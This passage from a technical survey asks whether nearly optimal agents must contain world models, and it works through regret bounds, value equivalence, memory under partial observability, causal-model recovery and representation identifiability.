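Nayebi's first theorem applies the lemma to goals of the "at most k or more than k" kind. The goals cover every state, action, next state and threshold k from 0 to N, where N is the number of tries. They all count equally, and the agent may choose at random. To estimate a transition probability P, an outsider adds the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all the thresholds, subtracts one half and divides by N. For an optimal agent, the sum is the median number of successes.

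If the agent's average regret is at most δ̄, the average error of these estimates is at most

2t × (average of √(P(1 − P)/N)) + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N,

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). The bound holds for every cut-off margin γ between 0 and one half, so one can choose the γ that makes it smallest.

The first term comes from thresholds near the median, where the margin is below γ. The proof places no constraint on the agent's bets at these thresholds. Their number grows only as the square root of N, so their effect on the estimate shrinks as N grows.

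At the other thresholds, each wrong bet adds at least c to the regret. The regret summed over all thresholds is about Nδ̄, so at most about Nδ̄/c of these bets can be wrong. Each wrong bet moves the estimate by 1/N, so together they can move it by about δ̄/c. Doubling the number of tries doubles the number of wrong bets the agent can make but halves the effect of each, so this term doesn't shrink with depth.

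Suppose δ̄ is 0.05 and every P is one half. If we choose the best γ and ignore the term of order 1/N, the bound is 0.085 for 10,000 tries and 0.057 for a million. It cannot fall below 0.05, because c is always less than 1.

A better proof could not remove this floor. Suppose that, in the goals about one transition with 1,000 tries, an agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 550. If P is 0.5, the agent should have switched at 500, and if P is 0.6, at 600. Either way it bets wrongly at 50 of the 1,001 thresholds, so its average regret on these goals is below 0.05. Since its choices are the same in both cases, any estimate based on them must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two.

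The worst-case theorem excludes this agent, whose regret is about 99.9 per cent on the goal with k = 549 when P is 0.5.

### Policies that always give the same answer

Most of these goals are also undemanding, which is hard to see from the average. From any state, the probabilities of moving to each of 20 possible next states add up to 1, so their average is 0.05. A model that sets them all to zero therefore has an average error of 0.05. If an agent's average regret in such an environment is 0.05, the bound above allows errors at least that large, so it is uninformative.

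A policy that always chooses "at most k" has an average regret of at most about 0.05 in this environment, because it is wrong only at thresholds below the median, which make up roughly a fraction P of all thresholds. With 1,000 states, its average regret would be about 0.001, even though it represents nothing about the environment.

Nayebi's later theorems exclude such policies by requiring that a share η of events be clearly likely (probability ½ + γ or more) and a share η be clearly unlikely (½ − γ or less). An agent that always bets the same way then has an average regret of at least ηc. With η = 0.2 and γ = 0.25, this bound is 0.13, so an agent with an average regret of 0.05 must vary its bets.

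The condition does not force an agent to pay attention to its surroundings. If half the questions were whether the sun will rise tomorrow and half whether it will snow in the Sahara, an agent could do very well by memorizing one answer to each. It needs to pay attention only if the same question has different correct answers on different occasions.

### One task or many

Agents that learn a model in order to plan usually plan for a particular reward, and many wrong models can then be as good as the true one. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise with the Bellman update, which uses the Bellman equation to turn a guess at each state's value into a new one. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of guesses if they give the same update for every policy and guess in those sets.

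For example, suppose a faulty lift goes to the top floor half the time and to the ground floor the other half. Suppose also that being on the top floor is worth 1, the middle floor 0.5 and the ground floor 0. A model in which the lift always stops at the middle floor predicts the right average value, even though it is always wrong about where the lift will go.

This model would fail on a second set of values in which only the top floor is worth anything. As in Letcher and colleagues' method, each new set of values adds one equation for each state and action. With 20 states and 5 actions, a model has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. If every transition has some chance of occurring, requiring correct updates for three sets of values under every policy typically leaves 1,600 of them free. Grimm and colleagues prove that only the true model remains once the policies cover every action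 and there are as many independent sets of values as states.

The agent may need less than this, because planning for one reward involves only the values that policies actually have under that reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, require a model to give the correct value for every policy and nothing else. They prove that any policy which is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the real environment. Yet the model can be completely wrong about features that don't affect the reward, such as the background of an image. For a single reward, then, there is no exact theorem that optimal planning requires the true transition probabilities, and so nothing for a tolerant version to extend. (Letcher and colleagues could recover a deterministic environment from one goal because they assumed that different next states have different values.)

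The errors can be useful as well as harmless. In the 2020 experiments, which included a simulated balancing task and navigation through four rooms, models with limited capacity led to better policies when trained for value equivalence than when trained to predict transitions. *VPFlow* (2026) reports a similar result for goal-reaching agents that plan from images. An agent reached its goal using a model that had learned to predict values, even though that model predicted its own internal states much less accurately than a model trained to predict them.

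Such a model may not transfer to other uses. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning in a learned model, trains its model to predict values, rewards and its own choices of action. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that this model is poor at evaluating policies that did not occur in training. MuZero partly avoids the problem by concentrating its search on actions to which it already assigns high probability, where the model is more accurate.

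The approximate theory of value equivalence bounds performance given the model's accuracy, not the reverse. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) shows that if a model gives the value of every policy to within ε, planning with it loses at most 2ε, because the model underestimates the best policy's value by at most ε and overestimates the chosen policy's value by at most ε.

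The converse is false, because a model that doubles every reward gets almost every value wrong but leaves the best policy unchanged, so an agent that plans with it loses no performance. Good planning for one reward function therefore does not force even approximately correct values, let alone correct transition probabilities.

### Settled error or error over time

In control, performance is often measured by either the error that remains after the system settles or the error while it is settling. Consider again the plant x' = −x + u + d with a constant disturbance d. One controller is proportional with a gain of 99, and the other is the pure integrator, u = −z with z' = x. Both start at rest.

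| Measure | Proportional controller | Integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Settled error | 0.01d | 0 |
| Largest momentary error | 0.01d | 0.55d |
| Total error over 100 units of time | 1.0d | 1.4d |
| Total error over 1,000 units of time | 10d | 1.4d |

The proportional controller performs better on the second and third measures, so neither measure favours a controller with memory. Over a longer period, the proportional controller's small constant error adds up and the integrator performs better.

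If the total error must stay finite over unlimited time, however large it is, the settled error must be zero and the exact internal model principle applies. But any observation covers only a finite period T, and a total error of E over that period is compatible with a constant error of E/T.

For agents that learn by trial and error, the two measures can even conflict. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly tries one of several options with unknown average payoffs and then recommends one. Its cumulative regret is the sum of its losses during the trials, and its simple regret is the loss from following the final recommendation. Cumulative regret is the right measure for a trial of treatments for a severe disease, because every patient matters, while simple regret is the right one for testing a cosmetic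 cream, because only the product that the company finally sells matters.

Keeping cumulative regret low limits how much a learner can know about the option it rejects. Suppose one of two options succeeds 10 percentage points less often than the other. A learner that tries each equally often over a million trials has a cumulative regret of 50,000 and learns the worse option's success rate with a standard error of about 0.0007. A learner whose cumulative regret is at most 100 can have tried the worse option only about 1,000 times, which gives a standard error of about 0.016.

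Keeping cumulative regret low can also worsen the final recommendation. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with three or more options, if cumulative regret grows only logarithmically with the number of trials, then simple regret (the shortfall of the final recommendation) can in general fall no faster than a power of that number. It falls exponentially if the learner samples all options equally. This advantage may appear only after many trials, though, and with a small or moderate number of trials, a learner designed for low cumulative regret can make the better recommendation.

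### What each measure forces

In this table, δ is a regret expressed as a ratio, δ̄ is its average, and N is the number of tries.

| Measure | Structure forced | Degradation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Settled error, with limited controller gain | A component close to a perfect generator of the disturbance | Roughly linear |
| Settled error, with unlimited gain | No memory | None |
| Total error over unlimited time, for linear feedback and constant disturbances | An exact integrator, if the total is finite | Not needed |
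| Excess entropy of outcomes | Choice probabilities close to those of an optimal regulator | Linear, with a constant that depends on the task |
| Difference in success chance, on a goal whose best chance is below the permitted difference | Nothing | None |
| Regret on one bet with margin m | The better bet, most of the time | Linear: δ(1 + 2m)/(4m) |
| Average regret on bets against K lotteries | The probabilities of the tested events, on average | Square root of 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²) |
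| Average regret on "at most k or more than k" goals | Transition probabilities, on average | Linear in δ̄, plus a term of order 1/√N |
| Worst-case regret on goals up to depth n | Every transition probability | At most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))), which shrinks with depth but not to zero with δ |
| Worst-case regret on one-step goals | No transition probability | None |
| Loss of value for a single reward | Nothing about features that don't affect the reward | None |

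## What must a nearly optimal agent remember when it cannot see the full state?

A nearly optimal agent must remember enough to distinguish most situations that call for opposite, confident decisions, provided those decisions come up often. It need not store this information as probabilities. The main evidence comes from Nayebi's theorems about agents that bet on what they will observe next.

An environment is partially observable if different states can look the same to the agent. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a corridor with four cells in a row. The third cell is the goal, which the agent recognizes on arrival, but the other three look identical. The agent can try to move east or west, and one move in ten goes the wrong way. Suppose it is equally likely to start in any of the three identical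 cells. If it tries to move east and doesn't see the goal, the chances that it is in cells 1, 2 and 4 become 10, 45 and 45 per cent. After a second try with the same result, they are 10, 16 and 74 per cent.

These probabilities are the agent's belief state. Its predictive state consists of the probabilities of future observations given planned actions. After the two tries, the agent has a 68 per cent chance of seeing the goal if it next tries to move west, and a 22 per cent chance if it tries east again. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) credits this idea to Littman, Sutton and Singh, and proves that some systems with a compact predictive state cannot be described by any model with finitely many hidden states.

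### Sufficient but not required

Classical theory shows that either a belief state or a predictive state is enough for optimal action. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once an agent has the correct belief state, knowing more about its past would not raise its expected reward. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) describes how the probabilities of a set of "core tests" determine those of all other tests.

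*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) shows that a memory that supports correct values for every action need not predict observations, although one that predicts both rewards and observations does support correct values. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes results that allow for error. These show that if a memory approximately predicts rewards and its own next state, acting on it is nearly optimal, but they also don't show that a nearly optimal agent must have such a memory.

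In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Listening carries a small penalty and indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. The optimal agent keeps listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door. It needs only a small counter to track this lead. An outsider who knew the starting odds and the accuracy of listening could calculate from a lead of two that the tiger is behind that door with 97 per cent probability, but the agent doesn't need to. The same counter is optimal for a range of starting odds, so the count alone doesn't determine the probability.

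Sometimes an optimal agent needs no memory. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* describes two states that look alike but require different actions on the way to a goal. A memoryless agent that acts at random is certain to reach the goal eventually, though one that always acts the same way never does. But if the agent had to reach the goal in two moves, acting at random would succeed at most a quarter of the time, so any agent that did better would have to remember whether it had already moved.

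### Goals about states the agent cannot see

In the same paper, Cifuentes extends Richens and colleagues' theorem to hidden states. If an agent's failure rate is below one half, its choices reveal every transition probability, with the same error bound as for randomizing agents that see the full state. This holds even if all states look identical.

The proof uses the same "at most k or more than k" goals as before. These goals have no deadline, so the best policy can move at random after its opening bet until it has made all N tries, and each try succeeds with probability P whatever the agent observes. The best possible chance of success is therefore the same as when the agent sees the full state, and the rest of the proof still applies.

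Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and explains that it holds because the goals refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Only the opening bet requires any knowledge. If all states look identical, the agent could not have learned P from its observations, so its knowledge of P must come from its design or from outside feedback on its success. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking a long time might make the theorem false.

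If goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent does not need to know the hidden dynamics. For example, when every state produces the same observation, the dynamics do not affect which goals succeed. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities an agent's choices would reveal in less extreme cases.

### Bets about future observations

Nayebi uses goals of this observable kind. Each test has a planned series of actions and an event, such as "try to move west once, and the goal appears". The agent bets for or against the event, and then the planned actions take place regardless of the bet.

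Nayebi measures regret against the best bet an agent with the same history could make, not against the bet of someone who can see the state. In the corridor, after two failed tries to the east, the best bet on the test above wins 68 per cent of the time, while someone who could see the agent's cell would win 91 per cent of the time. Better memory cannot remove this loss, and Nayebi's regret does not count it. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) gives an exact formula for this kind of loss when there are two options.

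The betting lemma needs only the event's probability given the history, so low average regret still limits how often the agent bets wrongly on tests with clear answers.

These tasks are themselves predictions, so success at them unsurprisingly requires predictive information. The limit applies to an agent with another task only if that task depends on similar bets. Opening a door in the tiger problem depends on such a bet, but wandering until one finds a goal does not.

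A single bet reveals only whether an event is more likely than not, and even an optimal agent's bets on every possible test may reveal no more about the underlying probabilities. Nayebi proves this with an environment of four hidden states, which works like a sealed lamp that will shine either green forever or red forever, whatever the agent does. Suppose green has probability r, which is more than one half. Any event about the lamp's future colours has probability 0, 1 − r, r or 1, and the best strategy is to bet on the event if "green every time" would satisfy it and against it otherwise. An optimal agent therefore makes the same bets whether r is 0.6 or 0.9. In a fully observed environment, deep goals reveal a probability because the agent can try the same transition many times. The agent can't do this with the lamp, because its colour is settled once, before the agent acts.

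### Recovering probabilities with several thresholds

Having the agent choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery solves this problem. The agent makes this choice for each of ten lotteries, whose chances of winning are 5, 15, 25 per cent and so on up to 95. An outsider can then estimate the event's probability as the share of lotteries the agent rejects in favour of the bet. If the agent is optimal, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true probability.

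A nearly optimal agent can be further off. For an average regret of 0.01 and K = 10, Nayebi's bound on the mean squared error is

2 × 0.01 + 1/(4 × 10²) = 0.0225.

The typical (root-mean-square) error is therefore at most 0.15, and errors of nearly this size can occur. For example, if an event has a 60 per cent chance and the agent's only mistake is preferring it to the 65 per cent lottery, the agent's average regret is only 0.008, but its choices imply a chance of 70 per cent.

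Using 100 lotteries would lower the limit only to 0.14, because most of the permitted error comes from the regret. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.05 with 100 lotteries would require an average regret of about 0.0012. Because the bound is an average-case one, the estimates for a rare history could still be completely wrong.

Nayebi also recovers the rules by which the predictive state changes after each action and observation, assuming that these rules are linear. This theorem has the tolerant form but requires a tiny regret. Even with two core tests, two actions and two observations, its conditions require a mean squared error of at most 0.0125, so they cannot hold at 0.0225. Its bound on the total squared error in the rules is at least 160 times the mean squared error. Bringing that bound below 0.1 would take an average regret of about 0.0003, however many lotteries the outsider used.

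### The cost of storing two histories alike

Nayebi's memory theorem concerns pairs of histories that end with the same observation. In the corridor, one agent has tried to move east twice and another has tried to move west twice, and neither has seen the goal. Both now see a plain cell. If each now tries to move west, the first has a 68 per cent chance of seeing the goal and the second has a 1.4 per cent chance.

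If an agent's memory is in the same state after both histories, it must bet on the goal with the same probability, q, in both cases. It bets wrongly with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second, so its average probability of a wrong bet is one half, whatever q is. If both margins are at least γ, the regret after each history is at least c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) times the probability of a wrong bet, so the average regret over the pair is at least c/2. In the corridor γ is 0.18, which gives 0.26. An agent that always bet against the goal would have exactly this regret.

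Now let an evaluator draw pairs of histories and tests at random, and let A be the probability of drawing a pair that the agent stores alike together with a test that calls for opposite bets with margins of at least γ. The agent's average regret is then at least Ac/2, so

A ≤ 2 × (average regret)/c.

For a regret of 0.01 and γ = 0.25, A is at most 3 per cent. This necessity theorem applies to nearly optimal agents, and its bound loosens linearly as regret grows. Unlike Wentworth's two-stage theorem, it doesn't assume that the agent stores as little as possible.

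### What the memory bound leaves free

The cost of storing two histories alike depends on the chances of the event after each:

| Chances of the event | Least average regret on that test |
|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.44 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.33 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.02 |
| 90% and 60% | 0 |

Confusing the last pair adds no regret because the best bet is the same in both cases. Meng and colleagues likewise conclude that an agent can confuse hidden states without loss if they share a best action. With bets against lotteries, this kind of confusion does add regret, but only slightly. An agent that stored a 90 per cent and a 60 per cent chance alike would have a single implied estimate for both, and by Nayebi's recovery bound its average regret with 100 lotteries would be at least 0.011.

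As with the frost forecasts, losing a distinction does little or no harm to the agent's performance if tests rarely or never depend on it. The theorem also doesn't limit what else the agent stores. An agent that records every observation and action satisfies the theorem, even if it works out each bet from scratch.

A nearly optimal agent can often discard its distant past too. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, study agents that remember only their most recent observations and actions. They assume that every hidden state can follow every other in one step and that every state can produce every observation, so old evidence soon loses its relevance. The loss from a short memory then shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose there are two hidden states, each of these transitions and observations has a probability of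 at least 0.4, and each step's reward lies between −1 and 1 and counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. The agent's total reward then lies between −10 and 10, and by their bound a memory of 23 observations is enough to come within 0.1 of the best possible total. An exactly optimal agent might need its whole history. The sealed lamp violates their assumptions, because an early glimpse of its colour remains relevant forever.

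### Modules, regimes and matching memories

Nayebi derives three corollaries from the memory theorem. One applies when the tests fall into separate blocks, such as questions about location and questions about battery charge. If a block makes up a share p of the tests, the limit on A within that block is 2 × (average regret)/(pc). With an average regret of 0.01 and γ = 0.25, this is 6 per cent for a block with half the tests. For a block with one test in 100, the formula gives 300 per cent, which places no limit on A.

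Nayebi calls this "informational modularity". The bound applies at any regret and requires the memory to preserve the important distinctions in each block. It does not show that the agent has separate modules, because a single number encoding both location and charge would preserve those distinctions.

Another corollary concerns regimes, which are background conditions that reverse the best bet on the same test. On some days, for example, the corridor agent's controls might be swapped, so that trying to move west usually takes it east. With the same regret and margin, at most 3 per cent of draws can produce two histories from different regimes that call for opposite bets but that the agent stores alike. Nayebi compares the resulting memory to moods and bodily drives, which persist and influence many decisions, but makes no claim about feelings. Low regret doesn't force the agent to keep a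 persistent variable for the regime, however. The proof just applies the memory theorem to pairs of histories from different regimes, and an agent that kept a log and inferred the regime afresh before each bet would also satisfy the corollary.

The remaining corollary states that two agents' memories must match up to relabelling, so that each agent's memory state determines the other's. It has stronger assumptions:

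- Both agents' regret tends to zero.
- Each memory is minimal, so that two histories share a memory state whenever they call for the same confident bets.
- Whenever two histories differ in their confident bets, some test calls for opposite confident bets.

The assumption about regret can be relaxed. Suppose that whenever two histories differ in their confident bets, at least a tenth of the tests call for opposite bets with margins of 0.25 or more. If both agents have an average regret of at most 0.001, the memory theorem, applied to each agent, shows that they can disagree about whether to store two histories alike for at most 6 per cent of pairs.

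Even zero regret does not guarantee that two agents' memories match, so no assumption about performance can replace minimality. An agent that records everything can bet exactly as well as one that keeps only what its confident bets require, and the larger memory cannot be recovered from the smaller one.

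## Does near-optimal adaptation to changed environments require a causal model?

An agent that adapts nearly optimally to a large enough class of changes in its environment must have an approximate causal model of that environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* for agents that know what has changed and whose decisions don't influence the environment. The world models discussed so far give the probable results of the agent's own actions. A causal model also specifies how the parts of the environment influence one another, which matters when something other than the agent changes one of them.

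### Causal networks and interventions

A causal Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. For example, suppose that air pressure is low on 30 per cent of days and influences both a barometer and the rain:

| | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a low barometer reading | 90% | 10% |
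| Chance of rain | 80% | 10% |

There is no arrow between the barometer and the rain, so the probability of any combination of pressure a, reading b and rain r is

P(a) × P(b given a) × P(r given a).

An intervention changes how one variable gets its value and leaves the rest of the network alone. If someone jams the barometer's needle at "low", the middle factor drops out and the reading carries no information about the weather. The chance of rain is then the base rate of 31 per cent, whereas after an ordinary low reading it is 66 per cent.

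Suppose an agent sees a barometer reading and decides whether to carry an umbrella. It scores 1 if it carries the umbrella in the rain or leaves it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. After a low reading it should normally carry the umbrella, but not if it knows the needle is jammed. An agent that knew only the correlation between readings and rain would still carry it when the needle is jammed.

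### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt consider interventions that change a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables. The rule might set a reading to "low" or swap "low" and "high". They also allow mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random. The agent knows the mixture but cannot practise under it. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment, and who must make good decisions there from the start.

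If the agent's policy is optimal under every such mixture, then its policies determine the arrows and probabilities for all variables that influence its utility, directly or indirectly. The main assumptions are:

- The agent's decision does not influence any variable that goes on to influence its utility. Carrying an umbrella satisfies this, since it doesn't affect the weather, but steering a car does not.
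- No single policy is best for every probability distribution over the environment's variables.
- The network includes every common cause of its variables.
- The outsider who reconstructs the network knows the agent's utility function.

The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a variable that affects the utility by two routes whose effects cancel.

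*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition by working backwards from utility. An agent that keeps its utility high despite disturbances must account for how the direct causes of utility affect it, then for how other variables affect those causes, and so on.

### Reading the network from the agent's choices

The proof mixes two interventions and finds the proportion at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose an agent should carry its umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.5, and an outsider wants to know the chance of rain when the pressure is low, which is in fact 0.8. The outsider hides the barometer from the agent, then sets the pressure to low with probability q and otherwise prevents rain. The chance of rain is then 0.8q, so an optimal agent starts to carry its umbrella when q passes 0.625. From this switching point, the outsider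 can calculate that the chance of rain at low pressure is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

The outsider looks for arrows by repeating the procedure with one other variable changed. If the mixture also fixes the barometer reading, the agent switches at the same point whether the reading is high or low, so there is no arrow from the reading to rain. Setting the pressure to high instead of low reduces the implied chance of rain to 10 per cent, so there is an arrow from pressure to rain.

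The outsider can then use these two probabilities to work out how often the pressure is low. If nobody interferes with the pressure, the agent's choices imply a 31 per cent chance of rain. This is an average of 80 and 10 per cent, weighted by how often the pressure is low and high, so the pressure must be low on 30 per cent of days.

The outsider can learn how reliable the barometer is only if the agent sees it, because the barometer affects the utility only through the agent's decision. With probability q, the mixture sets the pressure to low and makes it rain. Otherwise, it sets the reading to low and prevents rain. When the agent sees a low reading, rain is more likely than not if 0.9q exceeds 1 − q. If the agent's decision switches at q = 0.526, the outsider can therefore infer that low pressure produces a low reading with probability 0.9.

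The theorem makes the very strong assumption that the agent would respond well to an intervention on any variable, even one that nobody can control, such as rain. Richens and Everitt expect that agents which can handle fewer changes must still know part of the causal network.

### How the error depends on regret

Their second theorem allows the agent's expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, to fall short of the best possible by up to ε under every mixture. The outsider can then estimate every probability in the network with an error of at most γ(ε), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly for small ε.

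For the first step of the reconstruction, the constants are explicit. Let q* be the point where an optimal agent switches, and let Δ be the advantage of the better decision under the second intervention alone. At any other q, the two decisions differ in expected utility by

Δ × |1 − q/q*|.

A deterministic agent can make the worse decision only where this difference is at most ε, so it must switch within a fraction ε/Δ of q*. In the umbrella example, Δ is 1. If ε is 0.01, the agent switches between 0.619 and 0.631, so the outsider's estimate of the chance of rain at low pressure is between 79.2 and 80.8 per cent.

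The errors can grow as the outsider works backwards. To find how often the pressure is low, the outsider divides by the difference that pressure makes to the chance of rain, so a small difference magnifies every earlier error. For ε = 0.01 and a true share of 30 per cent:

| Chance of rain at low and high pressure | Possible estimates of the share of low-pressure days |
|---|---|
| 80% and 10% | 28–32% |
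| 35% and 25% | 15–44% |

Richens and Everitt prove only that the error in the probabilities themselves is of order ε, and they give no formula for the constant, which depends on how strong the links are. The theorem excludes environments where a variable has no effect on expected utility but includes those where the effect is tiny, so the constant can be arbitrarily large and no single value works for every environment.

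They also tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which influenced the other. The simulated agents chose at random between two decisions whenever both satisfied the regret bound. Even when the permitted regret was 30 per cent of the usual difference between the decisions, the method identified the direction of influence about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The simulation calculated the agents' policies from the true network, so the experiment doesn't test whether training produces causal models.

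### A link too weak to matter

The reconstructed network can lack some of the true arrows. Suppose the chance of rain is 31 per cent at full moon and 30 per cent at new moon, and an agent assumes 30.5 per cent throughout. Under any mixture of interventions, its estimate of the chance of rain is off by at most 0.005. It therefore makes the wrong decision only when the true chance is within 0.005 of one half. Such a mistake adds at most 0.01 to its regret, so an agent with a regret of 0.01 can ignore the moon.

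Under a mixture that makes it rain with probability 0.28 and otherwise leaves the rain to depend on the moon, the chance of rain is slightly above one half at full moon and slightly below it at new moon. A deterministic agent that makes the same decision in both cases loses about 0.007 in one of them, so an agent with a lower regret must decide differently at full moon and new moon.

Richens and Everitt's method includes an arrow only when the possible ranges for two probabilities don't overlap, so it never adds a false arrow but can miss true ones whose effect is of order ε. It is guaranteed to find the moon's influence only if the regret is below about 0.0036.

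An agent that must adapt nearly optimally to interventions can't ignore a strong causal link, even one that seldom matters in ordinary conditions. If volcanic ash caused rain but was present on only one day in 10,000, an agent could ignore it in ordinary weather with almost no regret. But an intervention can fill the sky with ash every day, and the regret bound applies to each intervention separately.

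### New environments and new goals

Adapting to a new environment requires more knowledge than pursuing a new goal in the same environment. Richens and colleagues show this with an environment whose state has two variables, one of which influences the other within a single time step. Transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal in this environment, but they are almost always compatible with either direction of influence.

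Suppose that at each step a machine's lamp and buzzer are either both on or both off, with equal probability. The lamp's circuit may drive the buzzer, or the buzzer's circuit may drive the lamp. The transition probabilities are the same either way, so the same policies are optimal for every goal about the lamp and buzzer.

Now someone wires the lamp permanently on. If the lamp drives the buzzer, the buzzer will always sound, but if the buzzer drives the lamp, the buzzer will still sound half the time. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain payment of 0.75 and a bet that pays 1 if the buzzer sounds. It now needs to know which device drives the other. A deterministic agent that makes the same choice in both cases loses 0.25 in one of them.

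Nayebi notes the same limit for agents with low average regret on many goals. Their choices reveal the effects of their actions, but not the causal relations between variables at the same moment. Even exact transition probabilities are not enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who recovered after one treatment would have recovered after another.

### When decisions affect the environment

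The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most robots and controllers. A self-driving car, for example, changes the traffic it drives through. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, drop this assumption for agents that adapt optimally. Their method recovers the causes and probabilities of every relevant variable except those the decision directly influences, so it omits the immediate effects of the agent's own actions. The outsider must also know some of the network around the decision in advance.

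This early version leaves nearly optimal agents to later work. The longer version, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), applies the approach to sequences of decisions in partially observable environments. It also gives conditions under which one adaptable agent's policies are enough to work out optimal policies for other agents in the same environment.

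### Agents that must find out what has changed

The theorem shows what the agent knows only if the agent has to adapt without practice. A doctor, for example, might arrive in each new ward knowing nothing, try treatments at random and keep the ones that work. An outsider could reconstruct the causal network from the policies the doctor ends up with across many wards. But the doctor need not have known any of it beforehand, because the information came from the patients in each ward.

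*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies agents that have to infer which environment they are in. Suppose a robot works in two buildings that have the same junction but require opposite turns there, and that it can tell the buildings apart by how much its wheels slip on the way. Its memory at the junction must then differ between them. If it reaches the junction at step t with probability at least ρ, a wrong turn costs at least g, and each step's reward counts for γ times the one before, the total variation distance between the two distributions of memory states is at least

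1 − 2ε/(ργᵗg).

For ρ = 0.9, γ = 0.99, t = 10, g = 0.5 and a regret of 0.02, this is 0.90. Someone who could read the robot's memory could therefore identify the building about 95 per cent of the time. The bound is uninformative if the regret is above about 0.2.

This tolerant theorem requires only that the memory distinguish the two buildings, which takes far less than a causal model. The paper's second theorem recovers transition probabilities from memory, but it assumes that the values of a rich set of test goals can be predicted from the memory, which good performance on the original goals does not guarantee.

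### Predicting an agent in a new environment

If we know only that an agent performs well in one environment, we may be unable to predict its decisions in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment, and ask which decisions it might make after an intervention.

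In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and 40 per cent of patients have a blood pressure of 1 on a scale of 0 to 1. A second drug will now set everyone's blood pressure to 1. The training data include results for the 40 per cent who already had that value, but leave open how the other 60 per cent would respond:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients who had blood pressure 1 and did well | 20% | 40% |
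| Possible success rate after the second drug | 20–80% | 40–100% |

Since the ranges overlap, the AI might prefer either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit the training data equally well. Treatment B succeeds 80 per cent of the time and A 20 per cent under one model, while A succeeds 80 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent under the other.

The ranges would be narrower if more patients already had a blood pressure of 1, or if we also knew that the AI's model was correct in other environments. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, no training data can rule out either treatment.

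Bellot and colleagues also allow for imperfect agents. If the AI reliably rejects a treatment only when it expects the other to do better by more than λ, then an observer can rule out a treatment only when the data guarantee that the other is better by more than λ. Errors in the AI's model widen the uncertainty too. With an accurate model, the AI might believe that B is worse than A by as much as 0.40. If its probabilities can be wrong by a total variation distance of 0.1, that figure rises to about 0.55.

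## Does a nearly optimal fit to data fix a model's internal representation?

Here, a representation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input on the way to a prediction. Most training minimizes average prediction loss, and a nearly optimal fit by that measure does not determine the model's representation. It determines the representation approximately if the model also gets the relative probabilities of very unlikely outcomes nearly right.

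### The exact theorem

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that predict which label goes with an input, such as the category of an image or the next word of a text. The model represents the input x as a vector of M numbers, its embedding f(x), and each label y as another vector of M numbers, its unembedding g(y). The label's score, or logit, is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and its probability is proportional to the exponential of the logit. GPT-2, BERT and ordinary image classifiers all have this form.

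The theorem is that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input and label, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map, which is the same for all inputs. Any linear function of one model's embeddings is therefore also a linear function of the other's.

The proof uses ratios of probabilities. For any two labels a and b,

ln( p(a|x) / p(b|x) ) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

If the models' predictions agree, the right-hand side is the same for both. M + 1 suitable labels then give M independent linear equations, which determine one model's embedding from the other's. The labels are suitable if the differences between their unembeddings point in M independent directions. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. It plays much the same role as minimality in the theorem about two agents' memories, because it rules out parts of the embedding that no prediction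 uses.

The theorem covers only the last layer, which feeds directly into the logits. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend it to earlier layers. If two models minimize the loss exactly and their later layers stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, their earlier representations match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The result does not cover models that only nearly minimize the loss.

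### Nearly equal predictions from unrelated embeddings

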